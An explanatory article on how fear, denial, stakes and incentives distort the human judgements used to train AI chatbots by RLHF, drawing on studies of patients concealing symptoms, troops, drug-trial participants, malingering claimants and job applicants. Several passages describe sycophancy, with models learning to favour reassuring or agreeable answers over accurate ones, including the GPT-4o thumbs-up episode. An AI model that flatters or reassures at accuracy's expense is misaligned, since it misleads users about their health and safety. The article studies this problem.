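# How fear, denial, attachment and stakes distort the human feedback used to train AI

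## Human reports as training data, and how they can be wrong

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly by using human judgements. Someone compares two answers and picks the better one, or presses a thumbs-up button during a conversation. The best-known way to train on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards answers that people will probably prefer, based on their past preferences.

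Each of these judgements is a report, meaning something a person states or records to inform someone else. A patient's description of a symptom and a witness's account of a robbery are also reports. Fear, denial, attachment to another person, or the prospect of losing something by answering frankly can bias such reports in a particular direction. If the same pressures act on the people who judge AI answers, the training data will be biased too, and a model trained on it may learn that bias.

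Suppose a man of fifty-five has noticed blood in his stool for three weeks and fears he has bowel cancer. He describes the bleeding to a chatbot. The company that runs it is collecting comparisons, so he sees two answers side by side. In one, he reads that piles are a common cause, that he is very probably fine, and that he should try not to worry. In the other, he reads that piles are common but three weeks of bleeding calls for a test, which he should book now. He picks the reassuring answer, and the company stores his choice as one row in a table.

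### From a choice to a trained model

The method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, gave them a short description of the task, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict those choices by giving every clip a score. A standard learning algorithm then trained the policy, the program that controlled the robot or played the game, to earn high scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the robot a backflip, a movement for which a good scoring rule seems hard to write by hand. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. This saves human time, but it also means that a single human judgement, good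 or bad, affects many cases that no human looks at.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the team trained a reward model on the pairs.
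3. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 with no human judging the results. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step needs a brake, because a reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy can drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons. Training therefore maximises the average score minus a penalty:

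average score − λ × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The larger λ is, the closer the policy stays to where it began and the less it changes to raise its score. In this experiment the contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers now keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single procedure.

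The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, which an S-shaped curve converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this method to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the odds of winning.

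If the reassuring answer has a score of 1 and the answer that urges a test has a score of 0, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose reassurance. Developers use the formula in reverse. If 73 of 100 people in the man's position chose reassurance, training moves the two scores until they are about 1 apart. For each recorded choice, the reward model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that choice, and training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. At a gap of 1, each choice of reassurance adds 0.31 to the total and each choice of the test adds 1.31. The calculation doesn't take into account why the man chose as he did or whether he has cancer.

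The choice also carries limited information. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. In mathematics, a developer can avoid this problem by checking the answer automatically. No comparable check exists for an answer to a frightened man, at least not when he chooses.

### Paid raters and users

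Ouyang and colleagues' project used about 40 contractors as raters, people paid to compare or score AI answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. They usually hadn't written the prompts, so they had to infer what the author wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that raters could misread the author's intent. Paid rating is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data-work platforms.

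User feedback comes from people rating their own conversations. Cai and Li (2025) write in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of whether an answer meets their own need, but nobody trains them, pays them to be careful or checks their ratings with test questions. Users also choose when to give feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart symbols that people attached to messages from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The hearts were concentrated in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A reward model trained on such data reflects a small and emotionally unrepresentative sample of what users do.

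Users have more at stake than raters. The man with the bleeding may need a colonoscopy, while a contractor who compares the same two answers has no health risk riding on which is right. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. It later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that it had come to recognise how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

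Having a calm contractor compare the answers does not entirely remove the problem, because the prompt is also a report. If the man writes that he has been bleeding for "a few days", a careful rater may reasonably decide that the reassuring answer is good enough, and the distortion then gets through without the rater making a mistake. Lambert lists as unsettled whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the answers, a question he credits to John Schulman, one of Ouyang's co-authors. The worry is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

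### Random and directional error

Researchers have mostly modelled human error as careless mistakes, such as misreading an answer, getting bored or pressing the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Cai and Li gave each user an attentiveness level between 0 and 1, where a user at 0 chooses at random, and filtered out users who seemed inattentive. In both models, mistakes pull the result towards an even split but can never reverse which answer people favour.

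Suppose 60% of people in the man's position would, if they were calm, choose the answer that urges a test. If one person in ten instead answers at random, the share choosing that answer becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. The reward model will slightly understate that answer's advantage but will still give it the higher score.

Fear has a different effect. Suppose it lowers the chance of choosing the test from 60% to 30% for four people in ten. The share choosing the test is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%, so the reassuring answer wins. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong number more precise. Chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000, but fear lowers it by twelve points in both cases.

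A directional error leans one way on average, so averaging doesn't remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for its effect. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose probability of preferring an answer has shifted by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. In the paper's example, f is 20% and δ is 0.15, which moves an even split from 0.50 to 0.53 and opens a gap of about 0.12 between two scores that should have been equal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training a policy on such scores can enlarge a directional error.

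Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on raters under strain, such as those who spend their days reading about abuse or suicide. They say that raters who share an employer, a region and a schedule may shift together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data is only about as informative as data from 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its average size. They present all this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that people who rate AI answers shift in this way.

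Fear makes some people want reassurance and others want the test tomorrow morning. If the two groups were equally large and equally affected, their errors would cancel in the pooled data. But a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, and the wording of a prompt can reveal which group its writer is in. A man who writes "please tell me this is nothing" probably wants reassurance, while one who writes "I need to know for certain" probably wants the test. The reward model can then learn a different bias for each kind of prompt, even though the biases cancel in the overall average.

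Screening for carelessness would not catch this either. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness from how often a user prefers the answers of the stronger of two models. A frightened user may read every word and still prefer the more soothing answer. If the stronger model is also the more soothing one, this method would rate him as highly attentive.

### Remembering, believing and saying

Between an event and the report of it there are several places where things can go wrong, and it helps to take them separately.

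The man may misremember the bleeding as shorter or lighter than it was. Memory errors matter a good deal for the symptoms he types in and for any rating he gives later. They matter less when he compares two answers, because both are in front of him. If he is asked a week later whether the conversation helped, he may remember the relief and very little of the advice.

*Believing.* He may remember all three weeks and still conclude that he has piles, partly because he wants that to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. When he then chooses the reassuring answer, he sincerely thinks it is the more accurate one.

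*Saying.* Or he may believe that he needs a test and still choose the reassuring answer. His wife may be reading over his shoulder, he may suspect that the company keeps a record an insurer could one day see, or choosing the other answer may feel like admitting something. In these cases his memory and belief are accurate, and only his report is wrong.

The company stores an identical row in each case, but the remedies differ. A promise of privacy may help people say what they already think, but it cannot restore a memory or change a comforting belief. Asking them on the day of the symptom helps memory but may make the fear worse. Repairing the data requires knowing, or guessing, which stage went wrong.

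The man may also have reported his preference accurately. He may know that he needs a test, intend to book one, and prefer the reassuring answer because he finds it kinder. In that case, a developer would be wrong to treat his preference as a judgment of the medical advice.

### What patients and witnesses can show

Much of the evidence on these distortions comes from medicine and eyewitness research, because in those fields someone can often find out what was true. A doctor can compare what a patient says about smoking with a chemical trace of nicotine in the saliva, or a stated weight with the reading on a scale. A psychologist can stage a theft in front of an audience, film it, and compare each witness's account with the film. These comparisons show the size and direction of an error. They also let researchers test remedies fairly, by questioning two similar groups in different ways and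 seeing which group comes closer to the record.

A preference between two AI answers often has no such record behind it. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty starts earlier than most developers suppose, with the assumption that a person has a preference and that the task captures it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and later work on decisions found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is on their mind. For example, people choose differently when an operation is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Raters also interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally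 supportive. The frightened man may have chosen correctly by the second standard.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing preferences for consistency instead of checking them against an outside fact, because a real preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded. People often fail this test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they chose the same side again in only 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. But the test is a weak guard against errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it cannot reveal a rater who misunderstands the criterion in the same way every time. By the same logic, someone who is frightened both times they are asked will give the same answer twice and pass.

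The comparison with patients and witnesses fits some kinds of feedback better than others. If a rater says the reassuring answer is "more accurate", a doctor can judge whether that is right, because whether three weeks of bleeding calls for a test is a medical question. A researcher can check the records to see whether the man had the test, and could ask him again once he has the result. A bare "I prefer this one" can't be checked in these ways.

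The settings also differ in how much people must remember and how much they risk. A witness may have to describe a stranger's face months later, while a rater has both answers on the screen. A patient who admits to heavy drinking may lose a place on a transplant list, while a user who rates an answer thumbs up or down usually risks much less. Findings from clinics and courtrooms can therefore suggest in which direction a report is likely to be biased and at what stage the bias arises, but researchers have to measure the size of the effect in people judging AI answers.

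## When fear or stakes keep people from saying what they believe

Most patients have withheld something their doctor needed to know. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults in two online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. These included disagreeing with the advice, not understanding it, eating badly, skipping prescribed medicine and taking someone else's. In one sample, with an average age of 36, 81.1% had withheld at least one, compared with 61.4% in the other, where everyone was 50 or older.

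Patients most often hid disagreement. About 46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older sample had at some time disagreed with a doctor's recommendation without saying so, and 32% and 24%, respectively, had not admitted that they didn't understand their instructions. These patients knew what they thought but left their doctors with the wrong impression.

Patients also hide more serious problems. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (2019), Levy, Scherer and colleagues used the same two surveys to ask about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in the younger sample and 40.0% in the older had concealed at least one from a clinician. In both samples, about 42% of those who had experienced abuse had concealed it.

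People who had withheld something could tick any number of reasons. The table shows how often they ticked four of those reasons, with the younger sample first in each cell.

| Reason for saying nothing | Everyday matters | Abuse, assault, depression or suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want a judgement or a lecture | 81.8% / 64.1% | 66.4% / 53.4% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% / 49.9% | 72.7% / 70.9% |
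| Did not want a difficult change or treatment to follow | 32.7% / 35.2% | 62.4% / 51.1% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% / 30.6% | 57.1% / 52.7% |

Shame and fear of what the doctor will think are common in both columns. When the secret is serious, people worry much more about practical consequences, such as what they will have to do next and who might read the file.

For everyday matters, the second most common reason was not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was (75.7% and 61.1%). The patient has a fair idea of what the doctor would say and avoids prompting it, which has little to do with the doctor's opinion of the patient. Someone using a chatbot can do this even more easily, by leaving out the fact that would trigger the warning or by choosing an answer without it.

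Sicker people were slightly more likely to have withheld something. Each one-point improvement in self-rated health, on a five-point scale, was associated with 13% lower odds of ever having withheld something in the younger sample and 20% lower odds in the older one. This may be partly because sicker people see doctors more often and so have more chances to withhold something. But if the pattern is real, doctors get the least complete reports from the patients whom a mistake would harm most.

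Knowing the listener well does not always make it easier to speak openly. *The Clinical Impact of Patient Embarrassment in Gynecology* (Butureanu, Balan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes embarrassment about the body from fear of being thought badly of. It describes research in which familiarity with a doctor eased the first but could worsen the second, perhaps because patients mind more about disappointing someone who knows them. In one set of results, 69% of patients saw a family member's presence as an obstacle to raising an embarrassing subject. The man with the bleeding faces the same obstacle when he chooses between two answers while his wife reads over his shoulder.

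All these figures are self-reported. Levy and colleagues expect that respondents understated their secrecy, which would make the true rates higher. Respondents may also have worked out their reasons afterwards. And because "ever" includes both a single lapse twenty years ago and a lifelong habit, the surveys show that concealment is widespread but not how much of it happens in an ordinary appointment.

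### Silence checked against records

Before deploying, US troops fill in a form that asks whether they have sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) compared these forms with the medical records of troops sent to Afghanistan. Of 465 people with a form on file and a mental-health diagnosis in the previous year, 224 (48.2%) answered yes.

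The other half may not all have lied. Some had diagnoses such as attention-deficit disorder and may not have thought of their appointments as mental-health care. Nevin's sample also includes only people who deployed, so it leaves out anyone whose frank answer kept them at home. Frank answers may therefore have been more common than the figure suggests.

A survey of British troops in Iraq comes closer to measuring withholding itself. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) alternated two versions of a questionnaire. One collected the soldier's name, service number and address, and the other collected nothing that could identify anyone. The researchers promised both groups that commanders would not see their answers. On the anonymous form, 4.8% of soldiers reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder, compared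 with 1.7% on the named form.

Asking for a soldier's name cannot change what he has lived through or what he believes about it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference must come from what people were willing to write down. But the numbers are small, fifteen people against five, and alternation is weaker than random assignment. For common mental disorders, the gap (22.9% against 18.1%) could be due to chance. Soldiers were also less willing to report the fear itself under their own names. On the anonymous form, 46.6% agreed that they would "be seen as weak" if they sought help, compared with 34.2% on the named form.

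The largest gap between what people reported and what records showed comes from drug trials. The VOICE trial tested tablets and a vaginal gel for preventing HIV in women. According to *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE*, the women reported using the products more than 90% of the time, but traces of the drugs in their bodies showed that actual use was around 34%. In the comparison of drug traces and women's accounts described in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, at most 10% of the women had acknowledged low use. Their accounts were no more accurate when they answered a computer instead of an interviewer, so the private methods of questioning that researchers often recommend may not be enough to get accurate answers.

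In FEM-PrEP, another HIV-prevention trial, some participants later admitted that they had hidden missed doses. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* reports that they mainly feared being scolded by staff and losing their place in the study. The fear of scolding resembles the embarrassment patients feel at the doctor's office. Losing a place was a material concern, because in VOICE, at least, many women had joined for benefits such as free healthcare and HIV tests.

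In an anonymous survey of 1,220 French airline pilots, *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing the certificate that lets them fly. If a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers, 54.0% said they would report symptoms. These pilots were predicting their own behaviour, and nearly half of those surveyed did not say they would report symptoms even with that guarantee.

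### When exaggeration pays

The error reverses when people gain from appearing more impaired, as someone claiming compensation for a head injury does. Insurers and employers send many claimants to an independent doctor for that reason. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies of such assessments, covering 9,794 people, most of them with brain injuries or chronic pain. Examiners classified 35% of people as exaggerating overall, with a range of 17% to 67% across individual studies.

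Darzi and colleagues rate the evidence as low in certainty, partly because nobody has validated the criteria that examiners use. The 35% also can't be used to work out how much the money added, because everyone in these studies had something to gain and there was no comparison group that didn't. For at least 39 of the 46 groups of patients, the criteria for exaggeration even require an external incentive. The paper's conclusion that almost half of women exaggerate is weaker still, because it rests on comparing studies that had more women with studies that had fewer, rather than comparing women with men.

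Examiners don't rely on instinct alone to detect faked symptoms, and for good reason. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which six actors went to a treatment centre and pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder. At first the clinicians noticed nothing. Once they knew there were impostors among their patients, they identified half of the actors but also wrongly accused 57% of the real patients.

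One kind of validity test checks for feigning by measuring performance. In a forced-choice test, for example, the examiner might show a picture and later ask which of two pictures the person saw. Someone with no memory of it should be right about half the time. Out of 50 questions, guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers only about three times in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. But Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who feign a deficit deliberately answer at random, which makes their scores look exactly like those of someone with a real one.

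Examiners use easier tests and stricter pass marks to catch more people who are faking. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* lists several ways to "fail", such as unusually poor scores on simple questions. These failures are more ambiguous than a score below chance. Examiners sometimes call them poor "effort", though faking a poor performance may take a good deal of effort.

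In the other kind of test, people go through a list of symptoms that includes rare, extreme or nonexistent complaints, and the score is how many of these they say they have. The share of people flagged depends heavily on which test is used. Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues (2026) gave 168 hospital patients two such tests in *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*. On a 75-item questionnaire, 26.2% scored above the cut-off for over-reporting, compared with 3.6% on a 16-item scale of unusual bodily complaints.

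How often failures are correct depends on how many people in the group are performing invalidly to begin with. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, found that 16% of patients in ordinary clinics failed a performance test, with rates from 9% to 25% depending on the test. They then worked through an example with a test that catches 69% of invalid performances and passes 90% of valid ones. If 10% of patients perform invalidly, 1,000 patients include:

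- 100 invalid performances, of which the test catches 69;
- 900 valid performances, of which it wrongly fails 90.

Only 69 of the 159 failures, or 43%, are then correct. If 16% of patients perform invalidly, the share rises to 57%, which is still too low to conclude that any one patient who fails is cheating.

Even these figures may be too high. Roor and colleagues took the 10% and 16% from failure rates, which were 10% in four studies that excluded patients with something to gain and 16% in the others. But a test that wrongly fails one in ten valid performances would produce a 10% failure rate even if every patient performed validly. On the same assumptions, a 16% failure rate implies that about 10% of patients performed invalidly. The difference between the groups is consistent with incentives having an effect, but the group without incentives included only 211 patients.

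Definitions vary so much that the published rates hardly measure the same thing. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* quotes figures for deliberate feigning from about 5% in clinics to over 50% in legal settings. Some of the over-reporting that tests detect may not be deliberate. Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues found that patients who have trouble recognising and describing their own feelings over-reported more, including among the 84 who said they expected no outside benefit (a correlation of 0.35 on both measures). Money might also change the symptoms people feel. *The Effects of Health Anxiety and Litigation Potential on Symptom Endorsement* points to evidence that financial incentives affect brain systems involved in placebo effects. A claimant who reports terrible pain may be lying, or may feel more pain because so much depends on the claim.

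### Job applicants and the direction of the error

Employers often give job applicants personality questionnaires, and applicants have a reason to make themselves look better than they are. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review that found roughly 30% of applicants fake, give or take ten points. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that reached similar figures by different methods. One used a technique that hides each individual's answer and estimated that 32% of US applicants exaggerate their good qualities. The other retested applicants under anonymous conditions and found that 30–50% had scored significantly higher when the job was at stake.

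Faking raises average personality test scores and reduces their spread, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*. Some applicants inflate their scores a lot and others not at all, so some rise above applicants who should outrank them. The ranking would stay the same if everyone inflated by the same amount and no score hit the top of the scale. Similarly, a user's mood distorts a comparison between two AI answers if it makes them warmer towards the reassuring one, but not if it makes them equally warmer towards both.

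Applicants also fake selectively. In research that Seitz and Ulitzsch describe, some people answered honestly, some adjusted honest answers towards those of an ideal candidate, and some gave only the ideal candidate's answers. The same applicant may fake their answer to one question but not the next, because only some questions seem to matter for the job, and because most people want to look believable and keep thinking of themselves as honest. This makes the distortion hard to remove with a single correction per person.

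The same person may understate or overstate a problem, depending on what is at stake. A soldier who hides nightmares to deploy may later describe them at their worst to get a pension. The man with the bleeding might play it down on a life-insurance form but exaggerate it to get an earlier hospital appointment. To predict the error, a developer has to know what the person thinks will happen after each possible answer, and a developer who sees only a thumbs-up seldom knows that.

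### What raters stand to lose

Paid raters may want the next batch of work. A company can check raters by including comparisons that its own staff have already judged, or by measuring how often each rater agrees with the others, and it can drop those who do badly. Either check will catch someone who clicks at random, but raters with unusual opinions also risk losing work if they say what they believe.

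Suppose a rater thinks the answer that urges a test is better, but expects 70% of the other raters to choose the reassuring one. If the company pays a bonus for matching another rater, she has a 30% chance of earning it by reporting her own view and a 70% chance by reporting theirs. When many raters make this calculation, agreement rises, and the company may mistake raters' guesses about each other for better data. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement. It is plausible because women in the FEM-PrEP trial hid missed pills for fear of losing their place, though losing a place in a medical trial is different from losing an hour of rating work.

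Incentives can also make reports more accurate, provided that whoever pays can recognise a correct one. Suppose raters are penalised for wrong answers on hidden test comparisons. If they have to judge which of two answers adds up a bill correctly, the penalty encourages care. But if they have to judge which answer a frightened man would find more helpful, it encourages them to guess which one the staff prefer. Rewards also only help people who could do better by trying harder.

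Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested effort and pay on a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse-gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. The workers had to say whether the figure was correct. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors. They assigned workers at random to different conditions:

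- Half had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others could simply reject it.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones.

The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which contained an error. Workers who had to supply corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The abstract mentions the missed errors but not the accuracy result, which makes the effect sound more damaging than it was.

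When correcting an error took a little extra work, people's mistakes shifted towards accepting whatever the AI had supposedly written. This could lower accuracy if more of the suggestions were wrong. Choosing between two chatbot answers usually takes one click either way, so the problem need not arise there. It could arise if raters had to write a paragraph each time they marked an answer as dangerous, because leaving it unmarked would be quicker. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person spot errors and another fix them.

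The bonus had no clear effect. It was small, nine workers in ten could not win it, and many may already have been doing their best. Some errors also required an understanding that a bonus could not supply. Workers caught 82% of the errors involving a misspelt or invented number, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. Earlier studies of pay that Beck and colleagues review had mixed results. In some, payment by results increased engagement, while others found no effect, and higher flat pay did not consistently improve the work. The experiment offered a small prize in a one-off task, so it did not test what happens when people fear losing their income.

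The workers' opinions of AI predicted more than the bonus did. Those who liked AI and automation let more errors through. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between workers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion, because the suggestion may lead them all into the same mistake. A company that rewards agreement would then be rewarding workers for making that mistake.

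### Facts missing from the question

The cases so far involve people who report less or more than they believe. A chatbot user can also give a sincere rating to an answer that was never going to help, because the question left out something important.

Suppose the man's father died of bowel cancer at fifty-eight. He doesn't mention this, or that he has been bleeding for three weeks, because he knows what the reply would be. He asks only whether piles can bleed on and off. The chatbot says they can, explains how to ease them, and suggests seeing a doctor if the bleeding continues. This is a reasonable answer to the question he asked, and he sincerely gives it a thumbs-up. His rating is accurate, but only as a judgment of advice for a man without that family history or three weeks of bleeding.

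The reward model cannot detect what people leave out. Suppose 100 people send that same question. Ninety have told the chatbot everything relevant, and ten have left out a parent's death or a sudden loss of weight. All 100 like the reassuring answer, so it gets a high score. That score is right for the 90 and wrong for the ten, but all 100 wrote the same words. Collecting more ratings would not separate the two groups, and neither would hiring a doctor as a rater, because the doctor would see only the question.

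Butureanu and colleagues describe doctors who also have to make decisions with incomplete information because an embarrassed patient has kept something back. But a doctor may notice that the patient's clothes have become loose, or may have treated his father, while a chatbot that sees only text has to ask about weight loss and family history.

If people hide things partly to avoid hearing how bad those things are, some will dislike an answer that begins by asking about them. They may prefer an answer that takes the question as it stands, and a company that trains on their choices would then teach its model not to ask. The surveys of patients make this a reasonable worry, but they cannot show how often users penalize an answer for asking.

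A woman might also ask a chatbot how to argue less with her husband. Fear, shame or loyalty might keep her from mentioning that he hits her. The chatbot advises her to pick a calm moment and listen to his side, and she tells it that the advice is thoughtful. This is decent advice for most couples who argue, but following it could be dangerous for a woman whose husband is violent. Because the other couples will also rate it well, the model learns to give the same advice to the next person who asks.

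## When denial and hope change what people believe

Most of the patients and soldiers who kept something back knew what they were hiding. Other people report what they believe but are wrong, because they have come to believe what they hoped was true. The man with the bleeding is one of them if he sincerely thinks he has piles.

Psychologists long disagreed about whether wishes have this effect. Kunda (1990) recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that critics in the 1970s argued they could explain every supposed example without it. For example, a student who has always done well has good reason to doubt a test that he fails, whatever he would like to be true. Kunda replied by describing how a wish might affect reasoning. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Without their noticing, the wish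 influences which memories and rules they look for. The man may correctly remember that a colleague's bleeding turned out to be piles and that he himself has been lifting heavy boxes, but not think of his father.

On this account, evidence limits what people can persuade themselves of. In an experiment by Kunda and a colleague, people saw a man get a perfect score on sample questions for a history quiz. Those who expected him to be their partner rated him as better at history than those who expected to play against him did. But even his future opponents rated him above average. They played down his score by giving more credit to luck and by assuming that the average student would also do well. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so their earlier beliefs can't explain why the groups judged him differently.

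The health studies in Kunda's review are harder to interpret. In two of them, researchers gave students a laboratory test for an enzyme deficiency that didn't exist. Students who were told they had it rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than students who were told they didn't. Denial could explain this, but young people who have always been healthy also have ordinary reasons to doubt such a result. Kunda's own study dealt with this problem better. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard much the same things about coffee. But the women had chosen their own coffee habits, so the heavy and light drinkers may have differed in other ways.

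### The price of a pleasant belief

Economists have approached the same behaviour by asking what a belief is worth to the person who holds it. The man may wait weeks before he learns what is wrong, and the wait is much easier if he expects piles. The pleasure or dread that comes from expecting something is called anticipatory utility. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations*, suppose that people's beliefs balance this pleasure against the worse decisions that optimism leads to. In a simple example, Brunnermeier and Parker define well-being as an average of two parts:

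well-being = ½ × (how good he expects the outcome to be) + ½ × (how good it will be on average, given what he does)

Optimism always raises the first part, and it lowers the second only if it leads him to do something worse. Suppose the evidence gives him a 10% chance of cancer, and he would book a test at any chance above 5%. If he believes the chance is 6%, he worries less and still books the test, so his optimism does almost no harm. If he believes it is 4%, he worries slightly less than that but doesn't book, and he could miss an early diagnosis.

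Something must also stop people from believing whatever is most pleasant. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, model people who read information optimistically but pay a cost for fooling themselves. These people reason correctly from the evidence as they see it, but they see it too favourably. In a set of slides, Leahy (2017) makes the cost depend on how far a belief departs from what a person would otherwise think. The belief that results is

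p(s) = μ(s) × e^(θγ(s)) / (the sum of the same expression over all possibilities)

Here μ(s) is the probability the person would give to possibility s without wishful thinking, γ(s) is how desirable s is, and θ is how easily the person can distort a belief. The penalty for distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so in this model a hopeful person's beliefs move away from the evidence towards what they want to be true, much as a policy in RLHF moves away from its starting point towards whatever scores well.

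When piles and cancer are the only possibilities, the formula multiplies the odds of piles by a fixed number. If θ times the difference in desirability is 1, that number is about 2.7. The man's beliefs then change as follows.

| Chance of cancer on the evidence | Chance of cancer he believes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 99% | 97% |

In the first row, his belief falls six percentage points, below the level at which he would book a test. The shift is largest in the second row, where the evidence is evenly balanced. In the last row, which might describe him after a biopsy, the same wish barely changes his belief. This agrees with Kunda's claim that evidence limits motivated reasoning. The sizes of these shifts depend on the value of 1, which is only an illustration.

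### Experiments that create fear

To test whether fear causes wishful thinking, researchers have to vary the fear and keep everything else the same. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that did this with 1,714 people. In the first, a patch of stripes appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants said whether it leaned left or right. They knew in advance that one direction was dangerous. If the stripes leaned that way, participants had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within about eight seconds.

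The shock depended on the stripes, not on the answer, so participants did best by answering as accurately as they could to try to win a prize. The researchers also varied which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result. They measured wishful thinking as the gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns. In the next three experiments, participants risked losing money instead of getting a shock.

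| People | Threat | Task | Gap in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Which way one striped patch leans | 4.1 |
| 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | Which way one striped patch leans | 16.5 |
| 426 | Losing £1 | Which way eight patches lean overall | 4.3 |
| 407 | Losing £1 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 8.5 |

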